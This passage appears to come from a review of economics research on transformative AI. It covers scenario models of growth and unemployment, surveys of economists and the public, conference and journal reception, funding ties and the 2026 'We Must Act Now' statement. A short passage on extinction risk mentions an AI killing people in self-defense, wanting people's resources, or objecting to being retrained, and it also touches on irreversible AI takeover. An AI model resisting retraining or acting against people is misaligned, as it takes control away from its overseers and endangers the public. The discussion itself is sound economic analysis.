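The probabilities are also out of date. METR's time horizons of up to 27 hours suggest that AI was near or past the slow scenario's level in programming by November 2026, four years early. However, METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance work. In February 2026, a separate panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than Karger and colleagues' respondents had, but its economic forecasts were much the same. This fits the finding that economists' growth forecasts depend little on what they think AI will be able to do.

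### From tasks to growth

Korinek and colleagues don't forecast anything. They ask what would happen to the economy by January 2030 if AI reached a certain share of its tasks. In their middle scenario, called "substantial", AI can help with 30 percent of the economy's tasks, measured by the wages people earn for them. Reviewing contracts might be one such task. People use AI in 40 percent of the individual cases, so it reviews some contracts and not others. The share of all work done with AI is therefore

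0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, or 12 percent.

AI makes each of these pieces of work about 57 percent more productive, or 0.45 in the model's logarithmic units. Wages account for 60 percent of income, so total factor productivity rises by roughly 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or 3 percent. GDP rises more, by 8.3 percent, mainly because firms respond by investing. By 2030 they have 14 percent more capital than they would have without AI.

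Other assumptions determine who gains. In the substantial scenario, AI works alone in three quarters of the cases where people use it, so it replaces 9 percent of human work. One new human task appears for every four that AI takes over, so the net loss is 6.75 percent. Labor's share of income falls by nearly the same proportion, from 60 to 56 percent.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
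| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Cases in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in January 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
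| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the model, unemployment depends on how easily people can change occupations. AI affects only cognitive workers, such as managers, accountants and sales staff, who make up 62 percent of employment. The second group is everyone else, from electricians to cooks. An accountant who loses her job to AI mostly has to look for work in the second group. In the modest scenario, an hour spent searching there is 17 percent as effective as an hour spent searching in her own field, which matches how often people switch today. Korinek and colleagues lower this to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, because many people would be trying to switch at once.

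In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers' wages are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, and other workers' wages are 34 percent higher. Total labor income hardly changes, while capital income rises by 81 percent. Fully compensating cognitive workers for their lost income would take about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare, and would still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. Korinek and colleagues note that no government has ever made transfers that large in response to a new technology.

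The scenarios are most useful for showing how quickly AI would have to spread. They start from an estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of tasks and people used it in 10 percent of cases, or 1.4 percent of all work. For that share to reach 30 percent by January 2030, it would have to double about every nine and a half months. To reach 12 percent, it would have to double a little faster than every 14 months. The starting point is uncertain because the 14 percent comes from records of Claude use and the 10 percent is a judgment based on surveys of firms. But repeated surveys could show within a year or two which path the economy is closer to.

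### Results that depend on guesses

The wage results depend heavily on how strongly the supply of capital responds to higher returns, a value Korinek and colleagues had to choose. With their value, average wages in the extreme scenario are 9.7 percent higher than without AI. If capital supply responded a third as strongly, wages would be 9.2 percent lower than without AI, and if it responded without limit, they would be 30 percent higher. So the model doesn't establish that the average worker gains, even over a few years.

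Unemployment depends just as much on how slowly wages adjust. If cognitive workers' pay could fall at once, it would drop by 42 percent in the extreme scenario, and almost nobody would be out of work for long. If pay fell very slowly, nearly a quarter of cognitive workers would be unemployed. The 17.9 percent figure lies between these cases because Korinek and colleagues assume that half of any gap between actual and market-clearing wages closes each year. They say economists don't agree on how fast this gap closes.

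They also list what the model leaves out. It has no recessions, so laid-off workers don't cut their spending and cause further layoffs, which probably makes the unemployment figures too low. A cognitive worker who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, although people who change occupation often take a large pay cut. The model also omits financial crises, political conflict and catastrophic risks from AI.

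The most important omission for wages is robots. In the extreme scenario, wages for workers outside cognitive jobs rise 34 percent because displaced cognitive workers can't quickly take their jobs and machines can't do those jobs at all. Capable robots would raise output further but remove much of that protection from competition.

### What the public's answers imply

In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults for Korinek and colleagues. They asked people when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, how much people would use it, how much time it saves, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job in a new occupation. They did not ask people to forecast GDP.

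Fifty-two percent of respondents expected AI to be able to run a small online business with no employees by 2030, and 39 percent expected it to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by then. Another 40 percent thought it would never make such a discovery. The median respondent expected AI to master six of the eight tasks, people to use it for 40 percent of what it could do, and a displaced worker to spend about eight months looking for work.

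Korinek and colleagues ran the model on the answers of the 3,259 people who completed every part. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI, very close to the substantial scenario. For a quarter of respondents the gain was 3 percent or less, and for another quarter it was 19 percent or more. The median result implies average growth of about 3.7 percent a year over 2025–2029, but when Karger and colleagues asked members of the public for that growth rate directly, the median answer was 2.4 percent. Either people don't work out what their views about AI imply for growth, or the model overstates it.

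There is some evidence that the model's inputs are too high. Counting tasks from the list implies that AI will be able to do 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030, but cognitive workers asked about their own jobs put the figure at 27 percent. Using their answer would cut the GDP gain by more than half. However, Korinek and colleagues based their time savings for 2030 on answers about today's AI, so that input is too low if AI saves more time by then.

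### Comparing 3.3 percent with 15 percent

The economists' 3.3 percent and the extreme scenario's 15 percent differ most in the period they cover. Korinek and colleagues report growth over the year to January 2030, the fastest year in the scenario. Karger and colleagues asked economists for average growth over the five years from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, and the economists answered when the first of those years was over or nearly over. The same five-year average can be calculated from each scenario's GDP figures.

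| | Average growth, 2025–29 |
|---|---|
| Model without AI | 2.0% |
| Modest scenario | 2.3% |
| Economists, overall forecast | 2.5% |
| Economists, if progress is rapid | 3.3% |
| Substantial scenario | 3.7% |
| Extreme scenario | 7.9% |

On this measure, the gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to less than 5, and the economists' forecast for rapid progress is close to the substantial scenario. Even this comparison may make economists look more cautious than they are, because the rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, nearly a year after the growth forecast period ends. An economist who expected such AI to arrive in the autumn of 2030 could reasonably have predicted that it would add almost nothing to growth during the forecast period.

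The scenarios also differ in whether they specify how much people use AI. The extreme one assumes that people use it in 60 percent of the cases where it could help, while Karger and colleagues described only what AI can do and let respondents judge how widely people would use it. Under Korinek and colleagues' equations, the extreme scenario's AI would produce the economists' 3.3 percent if people used it in about 12 percent of those cases, barely more than in mid-2026.

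Economists disagree about how fast firms would adopt such AI. With rapid progress, they expect generative AI to assist with 24 percent of work hours in 2030, up from about 3 percent in 2024. If AI raised productivity on that work by 35 percent, as in the modest scenario, and replaced nobody, the model would again give growth of about 3.3 percent. The economists' forecast is therefore consistent with AI that mostly helps people do their jobs.

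It is harder to reconcile with the AI that economists were asked to imagine, which outperforms most workers at no greater cost. Firms would have a strong reason to let such AI work alone. Economists do expect some automation, since they forecast that rapid progress would lower labor's share of income from 55.5 to 52 percent by 2030. In the model, that much automation would push growth above 3.3 percent unless something else held growth down. Several economists mentioned trade wars and social unrest, which might do so, but the model includes neither.

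The remaining gap is more striking because rapid progress includes robots that can do almost any job in a home or factory, while the extreme scenario has no advances in robotics. Economists therefore expect slower growth from technology that is, in this respect, more capable. Even with rapid progress, the typical economist gives only a 10 percent chance that growth would exceed 5.5 percent, so the extreme scenario's 7.9 percent is well above what most of them consider likely.

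The unemployment forecasts are also closer than they look. Economists expect a rate of 6 percent in 2030 if AI progress is rapid, about half the extreme scenario's 11.9 percent. But they also expect many people to stop looking for work, and official statistics don't count those people as unemployed. In the model, nobody stops looking for work, so the number of people with jobs is a fairer comparison. The economists' forecasts imply that about 5 percent fewer people would have jobs with rapid progress than with slow progress, while the extreme scenario has about 8 percent fewer than there would be without AI.

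The best evidence of a disagreement about economics, rather than timing, is the forecast for 2045–2049. Fifteen years after AI has surpassed people at most work, the median economist expects growth of 3.5 percent. Slow adoption is a weaker explanation over so long a period, and in most models of full automation growth would be far higher. But Karger and colleagues didn't ask about the years in between, so an economist who expected AI to double the size of the economy during the 2030s, and growth then to settle down, could have given the same answer as one who expected no boom.

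## How workshops and journals received the work

In Karger and colleagues' survey, economists individually estimated how likely rapid AI progress was. Since 2024, organizers have also held meetings where economists are asked to assume very capable AI and debate its effects. Economists have found the resulting work easier to present at these meetings than to publish in journals.

### From Asilomar to Washington

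The workshop at Asilomar in March 2024 led to the research agenda. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thank its participants for suggestions. They also thank the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, for funding. Basil Halperin and Philip Trammell, who have both worked on the growth models described above, were research assistants on the draft.

Thirty economists, AI policy experts and professional forecasters met in Boston on October 30 and 31, 2024, for a conference called Threshold 2030. The research group Convergence Analysis and the forecasting site Metaculus hosted it, with financial support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Participants worked through three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the mildest, AI is a better version of the chatbots of 2024. In the middle one, it beats people at 95 percent of well-defined tasks but still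 needs supervision. In the strongest, it outperforms people at all mental work and can fill nearly any job.

Participants first described life in each case. For the strongest case, they imagined unemployment as high as 40 percent and a basic income. They then made forecasts for 2030 based on what they actually expected from AI, and these predicted much smaller changes, with 9 percent fewer programmers, 6 percent more physicians and an unchanged labor share. The stories and forecasts are compatible if participants thought the strongest case unlikely, or if they expected firms to adopt AI slowly, as many did.

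The 40 percent is harder to reconcile with the answers of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, who expected 6 percent unemployment in 2030 even if AI progressed rapidly. Asking people to write stories about a changed world probably encourages dramatic answers, while a questionnaire with a graph of past data encourages cautious ones. The conference also produced more than 80 questions for forecasters and a complaint that hardly anyone was studying concrete policies.

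Agrawal, Korinek and Brynjolfsson organized the NBER conference, held at Stanford on September 18 and 19, 2025. According to the NBER, each author had 20 minutes, each discussant had 10, and the audience had 20 for questions. Brynjolfsson asked authors to "suspend disbelief" and assume a "country of geniuses in a data center," a phrase he borrowed from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Agrawal and colleagues explain it as millions of systems that match or exceed the brightest people in nearly every mental field and work 10 to 100 times as fast. Each author was to work out what would follow for one part of the economy.

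That December, economists, technologists, investors and policymakers met at Stanford to mark the second volume of the *Digitalist Papers* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025). In 2026 the meetings moved closer to government. The Windfall Trust, an organization that works on AI and the economy, held a workshop at the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington, according to its newsletter, *Brief #13*. More than 40 people from economics, technology and public policy discussed a 2030 scenario in which growth has nearly doubled but underemployment has risen from 8 to 14 percent and reached college graduates. They predicted more unrest and fewer births, and thought retraining would not be enough. The trust planned another workshop with the Bank of Korea for July 8. Korinek also prepared slides for a Bank of England event that year, including one with the question "should work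 be mandatory?"

The Washington scenario is far milder than the one at Stanford. If baseline growth is about 2 percent, nearly doubling it gives a little under 4 percent, close to Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario. A mild scenario suits policymakers, who can compare it with past recessions and ask which existing programs would be adequate. But they can't use it to work out what to do if wages stop being most people's main income.

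### How many authors suspended disbelief

Tom Cunningham, who attended the Stanford conference, thought about half of the papers discussed existing AI despite the organizers' request. This is one participant's impression, but readers can check it against the published volume. Judging by the summaries in Agrawal and colleagues' introduction, the sixteen studies divide roughly as follows.

| AI the study is mainly about | Subjects | Studies |
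|---|---|---|
| AI at or above human level | Supply of "genius", research bottlenecks, firms, work under AGI, meaning after AGI, central planning, public finance, extinction risk | 8 |
| AI agents and AI markets, which need much less | Competition among AI suppliers, economies of AI agents, the costs of making deals | 3 |
| AI and algorithms much like today's | Measuring GDP, workers' ability to adapt, helping people make choices, scientific method, the quality of information | 5 |

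By this count, between five and eight of the sixteen studies are about existing AI or something close to it, so "about half" is fair, though at the high end. The division is rough, since Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet's model of information, for instance, applies to today's chatbots and even more strongly to better ones. The count may also be too low, because Agrawal and colleagues had a strong incentive to emphasize each study's relevance to transformative AI.

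One reason Cunningham heard for the retreat to existing AI was fear of seeming credulous. That fear is understandable, because an economist who wrongly assumes AGI may look foolish, whereas many colleagues would share the mistake of ignoring it. Another likely reason is the availability of data. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre could measure workers' adaptability because the workers and their jobs already exist, and governments can use the result now. An author who ignored the request therefore wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

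Discussants did not appear to reject the premise in their published comments. Neil Thompson and his co-authors questioned some of Restrepo's assumptions but argued within his framework, and Matthew Weinzierl took the prospect of a new tax system seriously.

In *I think we will be ok*, Joshua Gans, who co-wrote the opening chapter, also recalls an audience that included "quite a few people", mostly from Silicon Valley, who saw a good chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. That discussion centered on the chapter by Charles Jones of Stanford.

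### How much to spend on preventing extinction

Economists who write about human extinction are especially likely to seem credulous. Jones is well placed to take that risk because he has been a co-editor of *Econometrica*, one of the profession's most prestigious journals. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he says the question at first seemed too open-ended for standard economics. He made it manageable with a tool that US agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

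That tool is the value of a statistical life, which measures how much people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use a figure of about this size. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is more than 5 percent of GDP a year.

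Jones compares the risk from AI with COVID-19. The pandemic killed about 0.3 percent of Americans, by his figures, and the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP as people stayed at home. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

People won't pay the full $100,000 if the money removes only part of the risk, so Jones built a model to find the best amount. In it, society spends a fixed share of GDP every year until the danger either strikes or passes. More spending lowers the risk but leaves less to consume, and each extra dollar lowers the risk by less than the one before. Society should keep spending until the last dollar's worth of consumption is as valuable as the lives it could be expected to save. His baseline has these assumptions:

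- Without any spending, there is a 1 percent chance that AI causes extinction in ten years' time.
- Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk.
- Spending one full year's GDP would eliminate half of the avoidable part, or a quarter of the total.
- An average American life is worth $10 million today, and people not yet born count for nothing.

The best policy in this baseline is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or about $4.7 trillion a year in a $30 trillion economy. This lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

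| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| At most a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

He also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks from zero to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or the money did little good.

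The 15.8 percent is hard to reconcile with the assumptions behind it, at least in the March 2025 version. Spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, cuts the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life. Even the first dollars, which do more good than the average dollar, return only about 40 cents each, so under these assumptions society shouldn't spend anything.

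The model gives a different answer because it seems to count the benefits of ten years of spending but only one year of the cost. Counting every year's cost reduces optimal spending to zero in the baseline and every other row of the table except the last, where it is about 5 percent. Agrawal and colleagues repeat the 16 percent figure in their introduction, and the two economists who formally discussed the paper don't mention the problem in their written comments.

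Correcting the cost weakens Jones's conclusion but doesn't overturn the case for spending. If the risk is 10 percent rather than 1 percent, the corrected model again gives spending of 15.8 percent of GDP a year. At a 5 percent risk, it gives 8.3 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates of existential risk were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, although those answers were not about a single decade.

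A much smaller program could also be worthwhile at a 1 percent risk. Gans recalls Jones arguing that people should be willing to pay $100 billion for a significant reduction in risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, spending that much would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk to Americans by just 0.003 percentage points. The model assumes that even the first $100 billion would achieve less than that, but nobody knows whether this is right because hardly anyone has tried to measure how much safety research reduces risk.

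Jones first faced a formal discussant at an NBER growth meeting in July 2025. This was Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who later also commented on Restrepo's chapter. In his slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (misdated 2023), Lashkari called the paper "admirably bold" and urged economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data. But he doubted much of the setup. He argued that COVID deaths could be counted and the cost of staying at home was clear, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it's less obvious what the spending would achieve.

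He also questioned whether society can choose how much to spend on safety separately from how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. If slowing AI down is the only effective measure, people have to give up growth to be safer, a tradeoff that Jones studied in an earlier paper but leaves out of this one. Lashkari also pointed out that the probabilities are themselves uncertain. A cautious government might plan for the worst estimate in a plausible range, which could justify spending more than the average estimate does. It would also learn more about the danger over time, so it wouldn't have to set ten years of spending in advance.

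In *Existential AI risk* (2025), a comment in the NBER volume, Judith Chevalier accepts Jones's main conclusion, saying it "seems incontrovertible" that society should invest significantly in reducing the threat. But she doubts that governments value protection from extinction as highly as Jones assumes, and uses asteroids as a test case.

She roughly estimates that the US program to find and deflect asteroids cost at most $3 billion and lowered the chance of Americans being wiped out within ten years by about 1 in 83,000. Across 340 million Americans, that equals saving about 4,100 lives at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's equivalent figure for a life ten years from now is $7.5 million. Governments therefore appear to spend far less on this danger than their own safety rules would justify, although 60 percent of Americans in a 2023 survey thought asteroid defense should be a top priority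 for NASA.

The fact that spending is low doesn't show that it should be. Chevalier suggests that the public may find very small probabilities hard to judge, and that each country hopes others will pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Both problems are worse for AI. The likelihood of an AI disaster can't be settled by observation, as an asteroid's path can, and a country that holds back its own AI companies gives others a reason to push ahead. She concludes that economists should work out how governments could agree to spend the money, a question Jones's model leaves out because it has a single decision-maker.

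Gans argued more optimistically that people won't slow AI down because it is too valuable to them, so a superintelligent AI would have no reason to fear them or kill them in self-defense. This addresses only one version of the danger. An AI might also want resources that people are using, or object to being retrained by owners who value it highly. Gans thinks the more pressing risks come earlier, when AI is strong enough for malicious people to do harm with it.

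### Where the papers appeared

Jones's chapter went from working paper to conference to invited book, a common route for this work. The University of Chicago Press scheduled the NBER volume for September 21, 2026, a year after the conference. The papers from the 2017 conference on AI took about 20 months to reach print.

An invited volume can be published quickly partly because authors don't have to persuade an unknown editor that the subject is worth studying. Each of this volume's three editors co-wrote a chapter. Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb wrote one together, and each also contributed to a comment on someone else's chapter. This is normal for NBER volumes, but it means the book is better evidence of what the organizers' circle thinks than of what the profession will accept.

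Journal editors are more independent. The table gives dates for some of the main papers.

| Work | First circulated | Published | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advanced AI** | | | |
| Nordhaus on whether a singularity is near | 2015 | January 2021 | *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* |
| Acemoglu and Lensman on adopting risky technologies gradually | 2023 | September 2024 | *American Economic Review: Insights* |
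| Charles Jones on trading extinction risk for growth | November 2023 | December 2024 | *American Economic Review: Insights* |
| The nine Grand Challenges | November 2024 | November 2026 | *Communications of the ACM* |
| **Present AI** | | | |
| Eloundou and co-authors on tasks exposed to GPT-4 | 2023 | 2024 | *Science* |
| The customer-service experiment | April 2023 | May 2025 | *Quarterly Journal of Economics* |
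| Acemoglu on productivity over ten years | 2024 | 2025 | *Economic Policy* |

Among the papers whose dates are known to the month, Jones's paper on extinction risk and growth went from working paper to print the fastest. The Japanese blogger himaginary (2023), in *AIジレンマ*, noted it as a new working paper in November 2023, and 13 months later it was in print in *American Economic Review: Insights*. That journal publishes short papers and belongs to the same association as the *American Economic Review*. None of the papers on advanced AI in the table appeared in a "top five" economics journal, though the customer-service experiment did.

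Both papers in *Insights* are about how to weigh the benefits of a powerful technology against its dangers. Neither models full automation and wages, as Restrepo's paper and Korinek and Suh's do. Nordhaus's paper does model runaway growth, but it concludes that such growth was not near, which is easier for a cautious editor to accept.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their agenda in *Communications of the ACM*, where it reached the people who build AI. Those readers are less likely than economists to take up its questions, and the economists it was meant to recruit had to find it as a working paper.

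Ordinary publication delays explain part of the pattern. The customer-service experiment took 25 months to go from working paper to journal, although it had data on real workers and a subject in great demand. At that pace, a paper first circulated at the time of the Stanford conference would appear in October 2027. Most of the literature on full automation dates from 2024 or later, so its scarcity in journals does not yet show that editors are rejecting it.

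### Growiec's complaint

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner wrote *The Economics of p(doom)*, which models growth when AI might cause human extinction. In *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare* (2025), Growiec says that audiences at conferences and seminars received the p(doom) paper well, but seven journals rejected it without sending it to referees. One was *Futures*, a journal devoted to studying the future, whose editors said the topic was outside its scope. An eighth sent it to referees and then rejected it.

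Growiec gives two explanations for journals' silence on transformative AI. The first is that journals prefer papers with data, and any data on AI are out of date by the time a researcher has analyzed them. The second is that editors find the idea of extinction too frightening to think about. He worries that if the silence continues, the public will assume that economists have ruled out transformative AI, and people will settle their views by reading blog posts, which are not peer-reviewed.

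He received eight rejections in roughly ten months. Delay can't explain these, because each was a decision, but bad luck could explain some of them. If journals independently turned away half of all papers without review, a paper would have about a 1 in 128 chance of being turned away that way seven times in a row. But the decisions aren't independent, because a paper that looks out of place to one editor will probably look out of place to the next. His rejections are therefore weak evidence of how editors treat the subject in general.

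The record doesn't suggest that editors reject papers because they deal with extinction. Besides the two papers in *Insights*, two top-five journals have published work on related risks. In 2015, the *American Economic Review* published a study by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck on how to avert several catastrophes at once. In 2016, the *Journal of Political Economy* published a paper by Jones on technologies that raise incomes but might cost lives.

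The preference for data is a more plausible explanation, and reputation probably matters too. Growiec says that Jones used his "stellar reputation" to get the warning into a leading journal. Acemoglu and Nordhaus both have Nobel prizes, though Nordhaus won his three years after he circulated his paper and before it was published. Editors may be more willing to consider an unusual paper by a famous economist, but famous economists also tend to write good papers, and this list is too short to separate the two effects. It would be more informative to compare how the same authors fare with papers on AGI and on ordinary topics.

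The referees' objections were also better than Growiec allows. One was that the probabilities of extinction were subjective and had no empirical support. Growiec is right that no such data can exist, but he also says his argument doesn't need them, because in most circumstances even a very small probability justifies more spending on safety. That depends on how small the probability is. In Jones's model, the best spending is zero if the risk is 0.1 percent, even before correcting the cost. Another objection was that the paper treats an AI takeover as irreversible. Growiec answers with a joke about film heroes, but he should have defended the assumption, because it makes the expected loss larger.

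Jones's 15.8 percent figure rests on costs and benefits that cover different periods, and this problem supports Growiec's broader argument. Two able discussants debated whether the paper addressed the right question and how likely extinction was, but neither mentioned the mismatch. A referee with several months and no audience might have checked. Work on extreme scenarios needs this kind of checking more than most because nobody can catch errors by comparing the results with data.

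One person who replied to Growiec had more success, placing about ten papers on transformative AI in peer-reviewed journals after many rejections. One suggestion was to start a "Journal of Transformative AI" with editors who know the subject. But skeptics might not read it or submit to it, and young economists would get little credit for publishing there until it built a reputation. Growiec has also worked with an existing journal. In 2025 he introduced a special issue of *The Polish Journal of Economics* on the economic impact of generative AI, a topic with plenty of data.

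### Who pays for the work

Agrawal and colleagues state in the first footnote of their introduction that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft funded the NBER conference and support the wider NBER initiative behind the volume. They do not discuss whether Microsoft, which sells AI, might benefit from the premise that AI will soon be as capable as a country of geniuses.

The conclusions don't look tailored to the sponsor. Athey and Scott Morton warn about monopoly in AI, and Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Funding is more likely to influence which questions economists ask. An author who assumes extremely capable AI for the sake of argument knows that the results depend on that assumption, but a reader who sees sixteen studies from a respected institution may take them as a sign that such AI is coming.

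Critics have made the opposite complaint about research on extinction. Lashkari quoted two of them to show how contested the survey cited by Jones is. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt called the work of the group behind the survey "a well-funded panic campaign" and said that effective altruists worried about extinction had paid for the survey and written its questions. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected more mildly that many of the questions take the perspective of people who already expect disaster. Biased answers would matter because Jones's result depends heavily on the size of the risk. Weiss-Blatt's point about funding is a reason to check the questions, but it doesn't show that the answers are wrong. Dietterich's objection is more useful because another team could test it by asking the same researchers differently worded questions and comparing the estimates.

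Other backers also have views about AI. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI and the Project Liberty Institute supported the *Digitalist Papers*, according to the press release from McCourt. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the Threshold 2030 conference, wants governments to take AI's dangers seriously. Microsoft and the Future of Life Institute disagree about a great deal, but both benefit if economists treat very powerful AI as a serious prospect. Economists who think it unlikely have no comparable sponsor for workshops on that view, but they need one less because ordinary departments and journals already support research on existing technology.

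AI companies' influence on the field is growing. The Economist's *Meet the world’s top AI-pilled economists* (2026) says that most of the economists it profiles "are not found in ivory towers". Korinek works at Anthropic and Alex Imas at Google DeepMind. Windfall Trust reports that Anthropic has pledged $350 million for research and retraining, alongside a policy framework built on three unemployment scenarios. If much of that money goes to economists, one company will be funding research, employing some of the leading researchers and supplying much of the data on how people use AI.

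Disclosing such ties doesn't give anyone else the data. The British government has tried to build a source of evidence that doesn't depend on a single company. Its AI Economics Institute, which the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson chairs, has agreements with more than thirty firms, including BT and Rolls-Royce, to share data on AI in their workplaces. The institute also planned a working group with Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Economists could use data from firms that buy AI to check what the sellers report, provided the institute gives access to researchers with no ties to either group.

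## The 2026 statement We Must Act Now and those who refused to sign

Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham, all advocates of studying transformative AI (TAI), organized an 88-word statement, *We Must Act Now*, and released it on July 13, 2026, without going through a journal. It makes three claims. The first is that AI may become far more powerful within ten years. The second is that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in much less time, with risks such as widespread job losses and opportunities such as much higher living standards. The third is that economists, governments and the technology industry must start at once to study how TAI would affect the economy, and to build the incentives and institutions that would steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

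The official announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), reported more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. Reuters' *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026), published that morning, reported 15. Two days later the list had nearly 2,000 names, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. People at AI companies also signed, including OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Silicon Canals notes that they signed in their own names and did not commit their employers to anything. Korinek was already working at Anthropic while he organized the statement, according to Buie-Moltz's *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

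### What a signature commits to

The first two claims are easy to accept, because "may" and "could" are true of unlikely events. An economist who gives radically more powerful AI a 10 percent chance, and gives such AI a 10 percent chance of transforming the economy on that scale, puts the whole prospect at 1 percent and can still sign honestly. The average economist in Karger and colleagues' survey, who gave rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance, could have signed without changing that estimate. So could the half of 16 leading economists who expected AI to cause no net change in jobs in a *Wall Street Journal* survey a month earlier (cited in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now*, 2026).

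Brynjolfsson told the *New York Times* that there had been "a notable change in the profession". He may be right, but the signatures are poor evidence of a change, since many signatories could have endorsed the first two claims in 2023.

The third claim commits signatories to studying TAI and to steering AI, without the qualifier "may". Most of the objections were to steering AI, and hardly anyone objected to studying TAI.

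### How Acemoglu came to sign

Acemoglu wrote on X that the organizers had approached him with a version he didn't feel he could sign, and that he helped revise it. Above all, he agreed with the ending. For over a decade he has argued for redirecting AI, and he considers the current focus on AGI "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work".

The critic Noah Smith suspects that Acemoglu got the steering clause in exchange for his signature. Acemoglu hasn't said which words were his. The clause could just as well have come from Brynjolfsson, who said at the launch that AI should complement people and not merely imitate them. In an August interview, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same* (Lichtenberg 2026), Acemoglu says he is pleased that Brynjolfsson increasingly calls for such a change, which has been Acemoglu's own "bugbear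 for almost two decades".

Acemoglu used to call much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless", and in 2024 he forecast that firms would profitably use AI for less than 5 percent of the economy's work within ten years. The progress of AI agents has since surprised him. He told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI’s Economic Reckoning*, that AI will "definitely" be able to do 10 percent of tasks or jobs within a decade, and that the disruption will be "huge". But with the cost savings he assumed in 2024, using AI for 10 percent of the economy's work would raise total factor productivity by only about 1.4 percent, which is about double his old forecast but far short of an industrial revolution. He still thinks it unrealistic that AI agents will do 40 or 50 percent of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested.

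So Acemoglu signed mainly because of the third claim. In the August interview he said he wanted tools that make workers more effective, a review of how wages and capital gains are taxed, limits on the dominance of big technology companies, and a stronger voice for workers. He also wants a better safety net. In June he had told Fortune (2026) that AI complements people most when it lets them do things they couldn't do before. His example was a tool that ignores the worst research in a field, reliably distills the best, and answers questions about it.

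Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist, signed the statement but thought it "too weak" because it contains no principle for governments to follow. He would have included the principle that companies should design AI to augment workers rather than replace them.

### The refusals

People who didn't want the principle Kurz wanted also complained that the statement was vague. In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) said he couldn't tell what he would be endorsing, since the text includes no policy. He added that if the organizers later published specific proposals, people would associate him with them whether or not he signed again.

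Smith took the word "steer" as a clue to those proposals, and he thinks steering is close to impossible. Inventors rarely know how businesses will use what they invent. In 1765, James Watt could not have foreseen most uses of steam power, so he could not have known whether his engine would create more jobs than it destroyed. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, predicted that AI would soon replace radiologists, but their hiring and pay then boomed. Smith also complains that Acemoglu has never explained who would do the steering, and expects any panel of experts to hand out rewards and penalties more or less at random.

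Finally, Smith argues that doing nothing may be right. Employment has held up since ChatGPT appeared, so today's AI may already complement workers fairly well, and a large intervention could easily leave them worse off. But he agrees that governments must act on AI's threat to security.

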